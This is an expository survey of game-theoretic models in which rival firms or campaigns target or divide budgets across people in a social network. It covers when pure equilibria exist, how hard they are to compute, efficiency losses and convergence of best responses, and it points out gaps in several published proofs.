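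Alon and colleagues' own counterexample remains valid at diameter three. Its 156 people are six hubs and three groups of 50, and the members of each group all know one another. Two hubs link each pair of groups, and each hub knows 30 people in each of its two groups. Suppose that Red targets a hub between groups 1 and 2 and Blue targets someone in group 3. Blue wins fewer than 60 people, but it can win at least 70, including all of group 3, by moving to a well-connected member of group 1. That leaves Red with fewer than 60, so Red moves to a hub between groups 2 and 3 and wins at least 60. Blue is again in a group that Red's hub does not link, so the same sequence of moves repeats.

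### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

When there are only a few influencers, a computer can try every combination of targets. Fukuzono, Hanaka and colleagues (2022) note in *The Existence of a Pure Nash Equilibrium in the Two-player Competitive Diffusion* that n people and m influencers give about n^m combinations, which is manageable when m is small and fixed. With 1,000 people, there are a million combinations for two influencers and 10^30 for ten.

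Etesami and Başar's *Complexity of Equilibrium in Diffusion Games on Social Networks* (2014) proves that the general problem is NP-hard by turning a number puzzle called 3-partition into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether 3r given numbers can be divided into r triples with equal sums. In the network, each number becomes a group of people of proportional size, and each possible triple becomes a person connected to the three corresponding groups. The game has r + 1 influencers, and a separate part of the network acts as a trap where one influencer has no reason to move but two can never reach a stable arrangement.

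If the puzzle has a solution, one influencer takes the trap and the others take the r connectors in the solution. Each influencer on a connector wins an equal share of the groups, which is slightly more than it could win by entering the trap. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one influencer on a connector wins less than an equal share and would do better in the trap. Once two influencers are in the trap, one of them always wants to move. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

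A computer can check a proposed equilibrium quickly by trying every alternative target for each influencer, so the problem is NP-complete as well as NP-hard. Etesami and Başar state their theorem for two or more influencers, but their proof requires the number of influencers to grow with the size of the puzzle. Ito and colleagues also show, in *Competitive Diffusion on Weighted Graphs*, that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of influencers. This is strong evidence that any algorithm for the problem has a running time whose exponent grows with that number.

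On some kinds of network, two influencers always have a pure equilibrium, so there is no need to search to find out whether one exists. Fukuzono and colleagues list trees, cycles and grids among these networks, and add several others.

### How adoption rules affect efficiency

*Competitive Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Kearns, 2011) uses random adoption instead of cancellation. A switching function gives the probability that a person adopts either firm's product, based on the fraction of their contacts who have already adopted one. A selection function then gives the probability that the new adopter picks Red, based on the fraction of those adopting contacts who chose Red. Selection is linear if this probability equals that fraction, so Red has a 30% chance when 30% of the adopting contacts chose Red.

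Some people may adopt nothing, so the firms' choices affect the total as well as its division. Goyal and Kearns measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the largest total the two firms could reach together divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. (In a constant-sum game, such as the contest with the share rule, this ratio is always 1.)

In one of their examples, each firm has one target, and the network consists of two separate communities of 10 and 100 people. Each community has two influential members who reach everyone else in it. If switching is linear, the firms choose the two influential members of the large community and win all 100 people. But if the probability that people adopt when only half of their contacts have is below 1/25, both firms can stay in the small community with 5 adopters each, because a firm that moved to the large one alone would win fewer than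 5 on average. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, since the firms win 10 people in total instead of 100.

Goyal and Kearns prove that the price of anarchy is at most 4 on every network if switching is concave and selection is linear. Under these conditions, a firm's departure never hurts its rival and never raises the total. Let W be the largest possible total. In the plan that achieves W, at least one firm, say Red, has targets that would win it at least W/2 if it played alone. If Red switched to those targets while Blue kept its equilibrium ones, the total would still be at least W/2, so one of the firms would get at least W/4. If that firm is Red, it must already earn at least W/4 in equilibrium, since otherwise it would switch. If it is Blue, then Blue would win at least W/4 with its equilibrium targets if Red left, and Red's presence cannot lower the total. In both cases, the equilibrium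 total is at least W/4.

The bound no longer holds if the switching function is even slightly convex. Suppose the function is x^r, with r above 1, and the network is arranged in layers, each influencing the next. If a fraction α of the first layer adopts, about α^r of the second layer does, then α^(r²) of the third, and so on. Halving α therefore reduces adoption only a little more than by half in the second layer, but by a very large factor after many layers, so a firm acting alone cannot profit by moving from a small network to a much larger one. With r = 1.1 and 30 layers, the price of anarchy can reach nearly 30,000.

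Networks can also magnify a difference in budgets. Goyal and Kearns define the budget multiplier as the ratio of the richer firm's payoff to the poorer firm's, divided by the ratio of their budgets. With concave switching and linear selection, it is at most 2 in any pure equilibrium, but it has no upper limit if selection favors the local majority even slightly. Suppose three people influence everyone else, and Blue has the budget to target two of them and Red one. Under linear selection, Blue wins twice as many people as Red. If selection depends on the cube of each firm's local share, and people almost never adopt until all three have, Blue wins eight times as many.

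### Targets whose opinions keep changing

In all these games, people keep the first product they adopt. In *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions*, Johnson, George and D'Souza (2016) instead let opinions change through DeGroot averaging, while influencers still target whole individuals. Each influencer chooses a limited number of people, who begin fully in its favor. Influencers with the same target split that person's opinion equally, and everyone else begins with a tiny, equal opinion of every influencer. After T rounds of averaging, an influencer's payoff is its average share of people's opinions. Finding a best response is NP-hard, but greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible payoff.

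Johnson and colleagues state that a pure equilibrium always exists if people talk long enough to reach consensus. This is true for two influencers, Red and Blue, with equal budgets, who can both target the most influential people. If Red swaps some of these people for others, the ones it gives up to Blue have at least as much influence as the ones it gains, so Red's share cannot rise above half.

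With unequal budgets, the claim fails even among three friends who have equal influence on the consensus. Suppose Red targets two of them and Blue targets the third, so Red's share is 2/3 and Blue's is 1/3. Red can raise its share to about 3/4 by moving one of its targets to Blue's friend, because it then has one friend to itself and half of another, while the third has almost no opinion. Blue then moves to the free friend to recover its 1/3, and Red follows. The published proof covers the case where Red stops sharing a target with Blue, but omits the case where Red gains by starting to share one.

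If discussion stops before consensus, equal budgets do not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. In the smallest version of Johnson and colleagues' counterexample, two influencers, Red and Blue, each target one person. Five people form a ring in which each listens to the one before, and each has two followers outside the ring. They talk for one round. Red does best by targeting the person immediately after Blue's target, where it wins two thirds of the opinion of someone who would otherwise side with Blue. This gives Red about 7.67 of the 15 units of opinion. Blue can respond to any choice of Red's in the same way, so a pure equilibrium would require both to hold more than half, which is impossible.

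In *Strategic Influence in Social Networks*, Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues (2018) study two influencers, one who always argues for opinion 1 and one who always argues for opinion 0. Each targets one individual in a network with DeGroot averaging. Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on the network. They find that influencers of equal strength naturally choose the same target, while unequal ones generally choose different targets. The stronger influencer targets a central person, and the weaker one targets a person who is easy to influence.

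Ann, Ben and Cal can illustrate this. Suppose that their ties are as before and that each person's opinion settles at the average of what they hear. To the person it targets, Red's voice counts as much as three friends' and Blue's as much as one friend's. Red's total opinion, out of 3, is then

| Red's target | Blue targets Ann | Blue targets Ben | Blue targets Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.25 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
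| Ben | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| Cal | 1.80 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

Red always wants to target the same friend as Blue, and Blue always wants to target a different one, so there is no pure equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, Red targets Ben and Blue randomizes between Ann and Cal. Ben remains Red's best choice as long as Blue picks Ann with a probability between about 0.24 and 0.76, so unequal strength does not make the equilibrium unique. If each party's voice counted as much as one friend's, both would target Ben.

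### What whole targets change

Each of these games has at least a mixed equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. Whether it also has a pure one depends on details such as the length of a line or the rule for ties. Rosen's theorem does not apply because the targets are discrete, with none halfway between Ann and Cal.

When pure equilibria exist, there is usually more than one. Etesami and Başar study two influencers on a cube whose eight corners are people and whose edges are friendships. Under the cancellation rule, any two targets an odd number of steps apart form an equilibrium. This gives 32 equilibria if swapping the two influencers' corners counts as a different equilibrium. In every equilibrium, each influencer wins four people.

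Divisible spending removes the obstacle for the three equally influential friends. Suppose they start evenly split between Red and Blue, and Red has 2 units to divide among them while Blue has 1. Under the share rule, Red spends 2/3 of a unit on each friend and Blue spends 1/3, and neither gains by moving any of its money.

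## Dividing a budget across a network, 2012 to 2018

A company that offers discounts to customers who tell their friends about a purchase has to decide who gets a discount and how large it should be. Avigdor-Elgrabli, Blocq and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Offline and Online Models of Budget Allocation for Maximizing Influence Spread* to show that earlier targeting models left out the size of the discount. From 2012 on, researchers studied how rivals should divide a budget among people. Whether such a contest has a pure equilibrium depends mainly on how the rivals' spending on a person divides that person's opinion.

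### Budgets in whole units

In 2012 Noga Alon and colleagues proposed a model in which an advertiser divides its budget among media channels, each of which reaches some customers. Soma, Kakimura and colleagues studied the best division for a single advertiser in *Optimal Budget Allocation*, and Maehara, Yabe and Kawarabayashi added competitors in *Budget Allocation Problem with Multiple Advertisers* (2015). Advertisers buy whole units, such as advertising slots. Each unit bought on a channel gives the advertiser one chance to win each customer the channel reaches.

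If one unit succeeds with probability p, then s units succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. Let P_R be the probability that Red would win a given customer if it had no rivals, and P_B the same for Blue. The advertisers approach the customer in random order, and the first to succeed wins. Red therefore wins with probability

P_R (1 − P_B/2),

because Blue goes first half of the time, and then fails with probability 1 − P_B.

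Maehara, Yabe and Kawarabayashi showed that this is a potential game, meaning that a single function of everyone's strategies, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. For one customer and two advertisers, the potential is P_R + P_B − P_R P_B/2. When only Red changes its spending, P_B stays fixed, and the remaining terms, P_R − P_R P_B/2, are Red's payoff. The same holds for Blue. Summing over the customers gives a potential for the whole game, and a similar function works for any number of advertisers.

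Whole units can be divided in only finitely many ways, so at least one set of strategies has the highest potential. Any such set is a pure equilibrium, because no advertiser can gain by changing strategy alone. Advertisers who keep making profitable changes one at a time must eventually stop, because each profitable change raises the potential. The three influencers on a line of six people could cycle through the same positions forever because their game has no potential function.

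The equilibrium may still waste money, but Maehara and colleagues proved that the best possible plan wins at most twice as many customers. If all the advertisers kept their equilibrium spending and added their parts of the best plan on top, together they would win at least as many customers as under the best plan alone. Because returns diminish, each advertiser's addition would bring in no more customers than it would if it replaced that advertiser's equilibrium spending. The advertiser would win at least that many customers for itself by making the switch, and in equilibrium no switch can win it more than it already has. All the additions together therefore bring in at most as many customers as the equilibrium itself.

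Ten advertisers with one unit of budget each can come close to this limit. Suppose one channel reaches ten customers, nine others reach one customer each, and every attempt succeeds. If all ten advertisers choose the large channel, each wins one customer on average. An advertiser who moved to a small channel would also win one, so none gains by moving and this is an equilibrium. Together they win 10 customers, although they could win 19 with one advertiser on each channel.

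Avigdor-Elgrabli and colleagues let customers pass the message on to one another after the advertising and found that the worst ratio is still exactly 2. Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2019), in *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature*, let advertisers divide their budgets as finely as they like. The ratio is then at most 1 + α, where α measures how much earlier spending can reduce the return on further spending. If two advertisers can each spend up to one unit on a single channel, and a unit succeeds with probability 0.1, this bound is 1.34. The bound also applies to the average result of no-regret learning, in which each advertiser adjusts its spending so that, over time, it does about as well as it would have with the best fixed plan.

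### When the higher spender wins each person

Masucci and Silva (2014), in *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks*, applied the Colonel Blotto game to a network. Two campaigns with equal budgets divide money among potential customers, and each customer initially prefers whichever campaign spent more on them. The customers then follow the voter model, in which each person repeatedly copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact.

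Opinions in the voter model are all-or-nothing, but the expected totals are calculated the same way as in DeGroot averaging. The probability that Cal has Ann's starting opinion after τ steps is the probability that a random walk of τ steps from Cal ends at Ann. Adding these probabilities over everyone in the network gives Ann's influence weight. The contest is therefore Blotto's game with people as the targets and influence weights as their values.

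Unless one person has at least half of the total influence, the campaigns have to randomize. If Ann, Ben and Cal are each equally likely to pick themselves or any one of their contacts, their long-run weights are 6/7, 9/7 and 6/7, as before. With budgets of 1, each campaign's spending on Ann and on Cal is uniform between 0 and 4/7, and its spending on Ben is uniform between 0 and 6/7. A unit of the rival's money then buys at most 1.5 units of expected opinion, whichever person it is spent on, so neither campaign can expect more than half of the total of 3. On average, each campaign spends 2/7 on Ann, 3/7 on Ben and 2/7 on Cal, the same amounts as in Friedman's definite plan.

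The theorem contains an error for contests that stop after a fixed number of steps. In both the statement and the proof, each person's value is a row sum of the voter model's matrix. These sums are all 1, so the network would make no difference. Person i's value should be ρ_i/n, where ρ_i is the column sum, or influence weight, and n is the number of people. The top of person i's range is then 2Bρ_i/n, where B is each campaign's budget.

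Masucci and Silva also show that the price of competition has no upper limit. They define it as what two rivals spend in total divided by what they would need to spend if they cooperated. Cooperating campaigns could win everyone with a tiny amount, because any positive sum beats zero, while competing ones spend their full budgets. They contrast this with an earlier result by Shishir Bharathi and colleagues, in which the price of competition is at most 2, but that result compares numbers of adopters rather than amounts of money. The campaigns also lose nothing by spending their budgets, because the money has no other use in this model.

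A campaign that would beat each of two rivals alone can lose to both when all three compete. Suppose X spends 0.2 on each of five customers, Y spends 0.5 on each of the last two, and Z spends 0.5 on each of the first two. X would win three customers against Y alone and three against Z alone. When all three compete, X wins only one customer, and Y and Z win two each.

### When rivals choose the same people

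Bimpikis, Ozdaglar and Yildiz, in *Competitive Targeted Advertising over Networks*, used a smooth rule and asked whether two firms with equal budgets would spend on the same people. Consumers in their model receive one message at a time about a type of product. With probability α the message comes from a friend, and otherwise it comes from outside. If Red has spent p on the person and Blue q, an outside message favors Red with probability

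p^k / (p^k + q^k + δ),

where k and δ are positive. The rest of the time it favors Blue or an existing brand that doesn't take part in the contest. A person's awareness of Red is the fraction of all their messages so far that favored Red, and friends pass on messages in proportion to their own awareness.

Red's long-run total awareness is the sum of this probability over all individuals, each weighted by (1 − α) times what Bimpikis and colleagues call absorption centrality. This weight equals the influence weight in the Friedkin–Johnsen model when everyone's susceptibility is α, so the weights again average 1. Unlike in that model, starting opinions have no lasting effect. Unlike the 1 in the share rule, δ belongs to neither firm, so both firms can take awareness from the existing brand, and the game is not constant-sum.

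If k is at most 1, the firms spend exactly the same amount on each person in any pure equilibrium. Suppose instead that Red spent more than Blue on Ann. Their budgets are equal, so Blue must have spent more than Red on someone else, say Ben. When k is at most 1, the firm that has spent more on a person gets less from its next dollar there. This leads to a contradiction:

- Red spends on Ann, so its return on Ann is at least its return on Ben.
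- Red has spent less than Blue on Ben, so its return there is higher than Blue's.
- Blue spends on Ben, so its return on Ben is at least its return on Ann.
- Blue has spent less than Red on Ann, so its return there is higher than Red's.

Together, these statements make Red's return on Ann higher than itself.

When k is above 1, the first dollars spent on a person have rising returns, and the firms may prefer to target different people. In one example with 11 people, two are hubs with centralities of 4.96 and 4.26, and the others have centralities of about 1.4. With α = 1/2, k = 2 and δ = 1, there is an equilibrium in which Red spends its whole budget on the larger hub and Blue spends its whole budget on the smaller one. Red's total awareness is then 1.24 out of 11 and Blue's is 1.07. If Blue moved its budget to the larger hub, its total would fall to 0.83.

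The same game has an equilibrium in which both firms randomize, each choosing the larger hub with probability 0.69. Each firm's expected payoff is then about 0.95, less than either gets when they split the hubs. Splitting the hubs reduces competition but gives one firm more than the other. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3/2, some large networks have equilibria in which one of two firms with equal budgets gains at least 1.5 times as much awareness as the other.

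### How much firms choose to spend

Bimpikis and colleagues then let each firm choose its budget, at a cost of ξ per unit, with k = δ = 1. Consider a single person who is worth v to each firm when fully aware of its brand. If the firms coordinated, they would choose their combined spending t to maximize v t/(1 + t) − ξt, which gives t = √(v/ξ) − 1. In equilibrium, each firm spends an amount b at which its own return equals the cost:

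v (1 + b) / (1 + 2b)² = ξ.

With ξ = 1 and v = 4, the coordinated firms would spend 1 unit in total and make a joint profit of 1. The competing firms spend 0.87 each, or 1.73 in total, and make a joint profit of 0.80. Each firm counts awareness it takes from its rival as a gain, although the two firms together gain nothing from it, so they keep spending after the combined return on further spending has fallen below its cost.

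The waste grows with a person's influence. If v = 9, the competing firms spend 4.34 instead of 2, and their joint profit is 2.97 instead of 4. Concentrating the same total influence in fewer people also increases the loss. The firms lose 1.22 in profit when two people are worth 4 and 9, compared with 1.11 when both are worth 6.5. "Inefficient" here refers only to the firms' profits, since the model does not measure whether consumers benefit from the advertising.

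Even so, both firms earn at least as much when they can target individuals as when they must spend the same on everyone. Targeting lets them spend less on people with little influence.

Mandal, Agrawal and Nath (2025), in *Likes, Budgets, and Equilibria*, extend this awareness model to any number of firms with equal budgets. They treat the rule that turns spending into awareness as a choice for a platform or regulator, and find rules under which the equilibrium is unique and maximizes the firms' combined welfare. Fazeli, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2015), in *Competitive Diffusion in Social Networks*, let firms spend on improving the product as well as on winning over influential people. Two firms with similar budgets put more into quality. As the gap between their budgets widens, they shift money to influential people, because quality improvements matter less when one product is already much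 better.

### Two firms under the share rule

Varma and colleagues combined smooth competition with starting opinions. Two firms divide their budgets under the share rule, the consumers talk for a time T, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its final share of their opinion. Red's payoff is

γ_R × (the sum of ρ_i times Red's share of i) − λ_R × (Red's total spending),

where γ_R is its revenue per unit of opinion and λ_R is its cost per unit of advertising. Blue's payoff has the same form. Varma and colleagues call ρ_i the agent influence power of individual i.

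Let y_i be Red's total support at individual i, meaning its initial share plus its spending there, and let z_i be Blue's. Red's share is y_i/(y_i + z_i), and spending more on i raises it at the rate

z_i / (y_i + z_i)².

This rate falls as y_i rises, as long as z_i is positive. Varma and colleagues assume that nobody starts out entirely on one side, which keeps z_i positive. Each firm's payoff is then strictly concave in its own spending, and Rosen's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium.

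The proof of uniqueness uses Rosen's matrix, with Red's payoff weighted by 1/γ_R and Blue's by 1/γ_B. Red's weighted marginal return on i changes with Blue's spending there at the rate ρ_i(y_i − z_i)/(y_i + z_i)³, and Blue's changes with Red's spending at the rate ρ_i(z_i − y_i)/(y_i + z_i)³. These terms cancel when the matrix is added to its transpose, leaving a diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries. Advertising costs don't affect the matrix because they are linear, so their second derivatives are zero. The equilibrium is therefore unique even though the costs keep the game from being constant-sum.

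### The formula for equilibrium spending

Suppose that every influencer spends its whole budget and spends something on every individual. Let y_ij = x_ij + b_ij be influencer j's total support at individual i, and let S_i be the sum of everyone's support there. In equilibrium, influencer j's return must be the same for every individual, so for some constant θ_j

ρ_i (S_i − y_ij) / S_i² = θ_j.

Adding these conditions over all m influencers gives

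(m − 1) ρ_i / S_i = θ_1 + … + θ_m.

The right side is the same for every individual, so S_i must be proportional to ρ_i. The condition for influencer j then makes y_ij proportional to ρ_i as well. Let X_j be the sum of j's initial shares over all individuals. Its total support over the whole network is X_j + B_j, and the influence weights add up to n, so

b_ij = ρ_i (X_j + B_j)/n − x_ij.

Influencer j's final share y_ij/S_i is the same for every individual:

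s_j = (X_j + B_j) / (n + B_1 + … + B_m).

This is Friedman's proportional rule with total support in place of spending. An influencer divides its total support in proportion to influence, then subtracts the support it already has to find how much to spend. The same formula gave the equilibrium amounts in the first example, with Ann, Ben and Cal.

Varma and colleagues derived a closed form for two firms. In their version, Red's spending on individual i is

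ρ_i k_R² k_B / (k_R + k_B)² − x_i,

where x_i is Red's initial share and k_R = γ_R/(λ_R + μ_R). The number μ_R is what one more unit of budget would be worth to Red, and k_B is the same expression for Blue. They leave μ_R and μ_B to be found from the budgets. Adding up the spending over all individuals solves for them, and the factor that multiplies ρ_i turns out to be (X_R + B_R)/n, as in the formula above. Bimpikis and colleagues describe a related earlier result by Carlos Lever, in which two campaigns spend on voters in proportion to the voters' weights in the final consensus.

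As an example, suppose that Red has a budget of 3 and Blue 1.5, and that they compete for Ida, Jon and Kay.

| | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence weight | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red's initial share | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Red's spending | 1.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Blue's spending | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Red's final share | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Red's initial shares add up to 1.5, so its total support is 4.5, and Blue's is 3. Red ends with 4.5/7.5 = 0.6 of each person's opinion. Before advertising costs, the payoffs are 1.8 for Red and 1.2 for Blue. If Red spent 1 unit on each person while Blue kept to its plan, Red would win 0.48 of Ida's opinion, 0.6 of Jon's and 0.76 of Kay's. Its payoff would fall to about 1.705, because it would lose share with Ida and gain it with Kay, whose opinion counts least.

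The network determines how each influencer divides its budget, but not its payoff. Influencer j's payoff is n times s_j, which depends only on the budgets and the sum of j's initial shares. An extra 0.1 of Kay's initial opinion would raise Red's payoff by 0.04, and so would an extra 0.1 of Ida's, although Ida has three times Kay's influence. The gain is the same because Red can spend less on whoever already supports it and move the money to the others.

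### When the formula gives a negative amount

The formula holds only if none of the spending amounts it gives are negative. Suppose Red's initial shares of Ida, Jon and Kay are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 instead. They still add up to 1.5, so Red's target for Kay is still 0.75 units of support. Red already has 0.8, so the formula gives −0.05 as the amount to spend on Kay.

Red cannot take support back, so it spends nothing on Kay and divides its 3 units between Ida and Jon. This also changes Blue's best plan, so the equal-return conditions must be solved again without Red's condition for Kay. Red then spends 2.02 on Ida and 0.98 on Jon, while Blue spends about 0.705 on Ida, 0.504 on Jon and 0.291 on Kay.

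Red's final share is about 0.596 for Ida and Jon and 0.620 for Kay. The shares are no longer equal because Red has more of Kay's support than it would choose to buy. Red has no reason to spend on Kay, since one more unit there would return 0.147, compared with 0.163 for Ida or Jon. Red's payoff is 1.7996, almost the same as before.

The simple formula often gives negative amounts when some people have little influence. In Varma and colleagues' 15-person network, where starting opinions are random and each firm has a budget of 10, it would give one of the firms a negative amount for five people. Their theorem sets that firm's spending on those people to zero, and it handles limits on spending per person similarly. If budgets are large enough, no amounts are negative, because everyone's target exceeds their initial share.

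### Reaching the equilibrium by best responses

Firms that don't know the formula might look for the equilibrium by responding to each other. Varma and colleagues give the best response in closed form. Ignoring costs, Red should spend

√(ρ_i z_i / θ) − 1 − (Blue's spending on i)

on individual i, or nothing if this is negative, with θ set so that the total matches Red's budget.

Two influencers who take turns playing best responses may never reach the equilibrium, although Bastopcu and colleagues state that repeated best responses lead there from any starting point. Suppose two people have equal influence and both start at 0.9 for Red and 0.1 for Blue, and Red has a budget of 10 and Blue 1. In equilibrium, Red spends 5 on each person and Blue spends 0.5 on each. But suppose Blue starts by spending its whole budget on the first person. Red's best response is to spend about 8 on the first person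 and 2 on the second. Blue then does best by moving everything to the second person, Red swaps its two amounts, and Blue moves back to the first person, so the cycle repeats forever.

Whether taking turns works depends on how unequal the influencers are. Let Y be Red's total support over the whole network and Z be Blue's. Near an equilibrium in which both spend on everyone, one full round of best responses multiplies any error in Blue's spending by

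−(Y − Z)² / (4YZ).

The errors shrink if the multiplier is between −1 and 0, which requires the stronger influencer to have less than about 5.83 times the support of the weaker one. In the contest over Ida, Jon and Kay, the multiplier is −0.04, so the errors nearly vanish within a few rounds. In the example that cycles, Y is 11.8 and Z is 1.2, so the multiplier is −1.98.

Varma and colleagues use a gentler process, in which both firms move continuously toward their current best responses at the same time. They cite earlier work for its convergence, and a short argument confirms it. Leave out costs and let u(a, b) be Red's payoff when Red plays a and Blue plays b, in units that make the game constant-sum. Let a* be Red's best response to b and b* be Blue's best response to a. The amount that the two could gain in total by switching is

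V = u(a*, b) − u(a, b*).

As b moves toward b*, the first term changes at a rate of at most u(a*, b*) − u(a*, b), because u is convex in b. As a moves toward a*, the second term changes at a rate of at least u(a*, b*) − u(a, b*), because u is concave in a. The best responses also shift, but small shifts around an optimum have no first-order effect. Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that V falls at a rate of at least V, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), and the firms approach the only point where neither can gain. Linear advertising costs do not affect the result, because adding Blue's costs to Red's payoff, and Red's to Blue's, makes the game constant-sum without changing either firm's incentives.

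Firms can imitate this process by moving only a small part of the way toward their best responses each time. In the example that cycles, Red would shift a little money toward the first person instead of 3 units at once, and Blue would have less reason to abandon that person.

### What targeting is worth

Finding the influence weights costs money, so Varma and colleagues ask how much a firm gains from knowing them. They compare targeting with broadcasting, which means spending the same amount on everyone. They define the gain of targeting as the percentage by which Red's payoff rises if Red switches from broadcasting to its best response while Blue keeps broadcasting.

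In their simulations, 100 people start out evenly split between the firms, and each firm has a budget of 10. Leaders have an influence weight of C, and everyone else has a weight of 1. Red's gain from targeting rises with C but levels off when there are very few leaders, because extra spending on the same person has diminishing returns. For C = 10, Red gains about 4% with one leader and about 18% with ten. With ten leaders, Red spends one unit on each of them and nothing on anyone else. Targeting would gain nothing if everyone were a leader.

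These weights average more than 1, so no network could produce them under the model's rules. Dividing them all by their average would fix this without changing the ratio between leaders' weights and others'. The percentage gains would barely change, because the advertising costs in the simulation are small compared with the revenue.

The gain also depends on Blue continuing to broadcast. If both firms target in the example with ten leaders, each wins half of everyone's opinion, as it would if both broadcast. But neither firm can safely stop targeting, because its rival would then get the 18% gain.

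## Existence and uniqueness for any number of influencers, 2021 to 2025

Varma and colleagues proved that the game between two firms under the share rule has exactly one equilibrium. The formula for equilibrium spending covers any number of influencers, but only if each of them spends something on every individual. In 2021, Christia and colleagues published a theorem that covers any number of influencers without that restriction.

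### The theorem

Individuals in this model follow Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, and everyone gives some weight to their own innate opinion. Influencers spend money to influence innate opinions under the share rule, and individuals then talk until their expressed opinions settle. Let z_j be the list of influencer j's final shares of each individual's opinion. Influencer j's payoff is f_j(z_j), so the other influencers' shares affect it only through j's own shares.

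The theorem makes four claims:

- A pure equilibrium exists if every f_j is non-decreasing and convex, and the payoffs add up to 1 for every possible set of final opinions.
- There is only one if, in addition, every f_j is continuous and strictly increasing, and no initial opinion share x_ij is zero.
- If the influencers play repeatedly and use no-regret learning, their average strategies converge to a pure equilibrium.
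- If every f_j is also linear, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The total of 1 is only a choice of units, and any other constant would do.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The proof begins with one individual. If influencer j spends b_ij on individual i and its rivals together spend r, its share there is

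(x_ij + b_ij) / (1 + b_ij + r).

As r grows, this share falls more and more slowly, so it is convex in r.

This property still holds after people talk, because each person's final share for Red is a weighted average of the shares just after the spending. Spending cannot change the weights, and a weighted average of convex functions is convex.

The payoff function f_j preserves this convexity, so influencer j's payoff is also convex in its rivals' spending. When the rivals spend halfway between two plans, each final share is at most the average of its values under the two plans. Since f_j is non-decreasing, the payoff is at most f_j evaluated at those averages. Since f_j is convex, that value is at most the average of the two payoffs.

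Because the payoffs sum to 1, Red's payoff is 1 minus the payoffs of all the others. Each of those payoffs is convex in Red's spending, since Red is a rival, and 1 minus a sum of convex functions is concave. Red's payoff is therefore concave in Red's own spending. The same holds for every influencer, so a pure equilibrium exists by Rosen's theorem.

A game is socially concave if some weighted sum of the payoffs is concave and each player's payoff is convex in the other players' strategies. These are two of Goodman's three conditions. Eyal Even-Dar, Yishay Mansour and Uri Nadav introduced the term in 2009, and Nadav's doctoral thesis uses the same subtraction to prove that every such game is concave.

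### Which payoffs the theorem covers

Christia and colleagues write that convex payoffs with a constant sum cover a broad range of natural games. A short argument not in their paper shows that all such payoffs are linear plus a constant.

Consider final opinions that are divided between Red and Blue alone. If Red's shares are z, Blue's are 1 − z, so

f_Red(z) = constant − f_Blue(1 − z).

Since f_Blue is convex, the right side is concave in z. Red's payoff is therefore both convex and concave, so it equals a constant plus w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n for some weights w_i. Blue's weights must be the same, because when a little of Ann's opinion moves from Blue to Red, the total stays constant only if both value Ann equally.

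For example, suppose there is one voter and Red's payoff is the square of its share, perhaps because Red values a landslide. If Blue's share is y, Blue's payoff must be 1 − (1 − y)², or 2y − y². This payoff is concave in y, which violates the convexity assumption.

The theorem therefore covers fewer games than it appears to. It excludes a contest between a party that cares mostly about pensioners and one that cares mostly about students. It also excludes a party that only wants a majority, because that party's payoff jumps at one half. But linear payoffs are always continuous, so the continuity assumption is unnecessary, and the claim about fast computation covers every game in which the theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

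The game reduces to the familiar contest, in which each influencer's payoff is a constant plus the sum over individuals i of ρ_i times the influencer's share of i just after the spending. The only change is that ρ_i now weights i's effect on each person's final opinion by that person's value w.

The same method of proof works when influencers earn different revenues per unit of opinion and pay advertising costs that are linear or convex in their own spending. If each payoff is weighted by 1 divided by the influencer's revenue rate, the weighted sum is a constant minus costs, which is concave. Costs don't affect how a payoff depends on rivals' spending, so the game is still socially concave. Varma and colleagues' result with advertising costs therefore extends to any number of firms.

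In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024) study a contest of this kind among web publishers. Each publisher edits a document to match what users search for, and incurs a penalty for straying from the original. A search engine gives each publisher a share of exposure proportional to g(d), where d is the distance between the document and the search and g is a decreasing function. They prove that three statements are equivalent: g is concave, every game with this rule is concave, and every game with this rule is socially concave.

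Existence and the result on no-regret learning carry over to influencers if a concave, increasing function of total support, such as its square root, replaces total support in the share rule. This is because each share remains concave in the influencer's own spending and convex in its rivals' spending.

An equilibrium also exists if influencers value individuals differently, because any sum of concave functions is concave. Uniqueness and convergence are then no longer guaranteed.

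### A gap in the uniqueness proof

To prove uniqueness, Christia and colleagues turn the search for an equilibrium into a minimization problem. For any set of strategies b, let Ω(b) be the sum of what each influencer would earn from its best response to the others' strategies in b. A best response earns at least as much as the current strategy, so Ω(b) is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when b is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by switching.

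Ω is convex because an influencer's payoff from any fixed strategy is convex in the others' strategies, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. If b and b′ are both equilibria, Ω is therefore at most 1 at their midpoint. If the convexity is strict there, Ω is below 1, which is impossible.

The proof gets strictness from the assertion that each payoff is strictly convex in the other influencers' strategies taken together. This is true for two influencers but not for three or more. Suppose Blue spends 1 unit on Ann and Green spends 1 on Ben, and then they swap. Red faces 1 unit of rival spending on each person before the swap, after it, and at the halfway point, where Blue and Green each spend half a unit on each person. Red's payoff is the same at all three points, so it is not strictly convex along the line between them.

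Nadav's thesis contains the same slip. It describes payoffs as strictly convex in the other players' strategies when bidders share a resource in proportion to their bids. With three or more bidders, each payoff again depends only on the sum of the others' bids, so the convexity is not strict.

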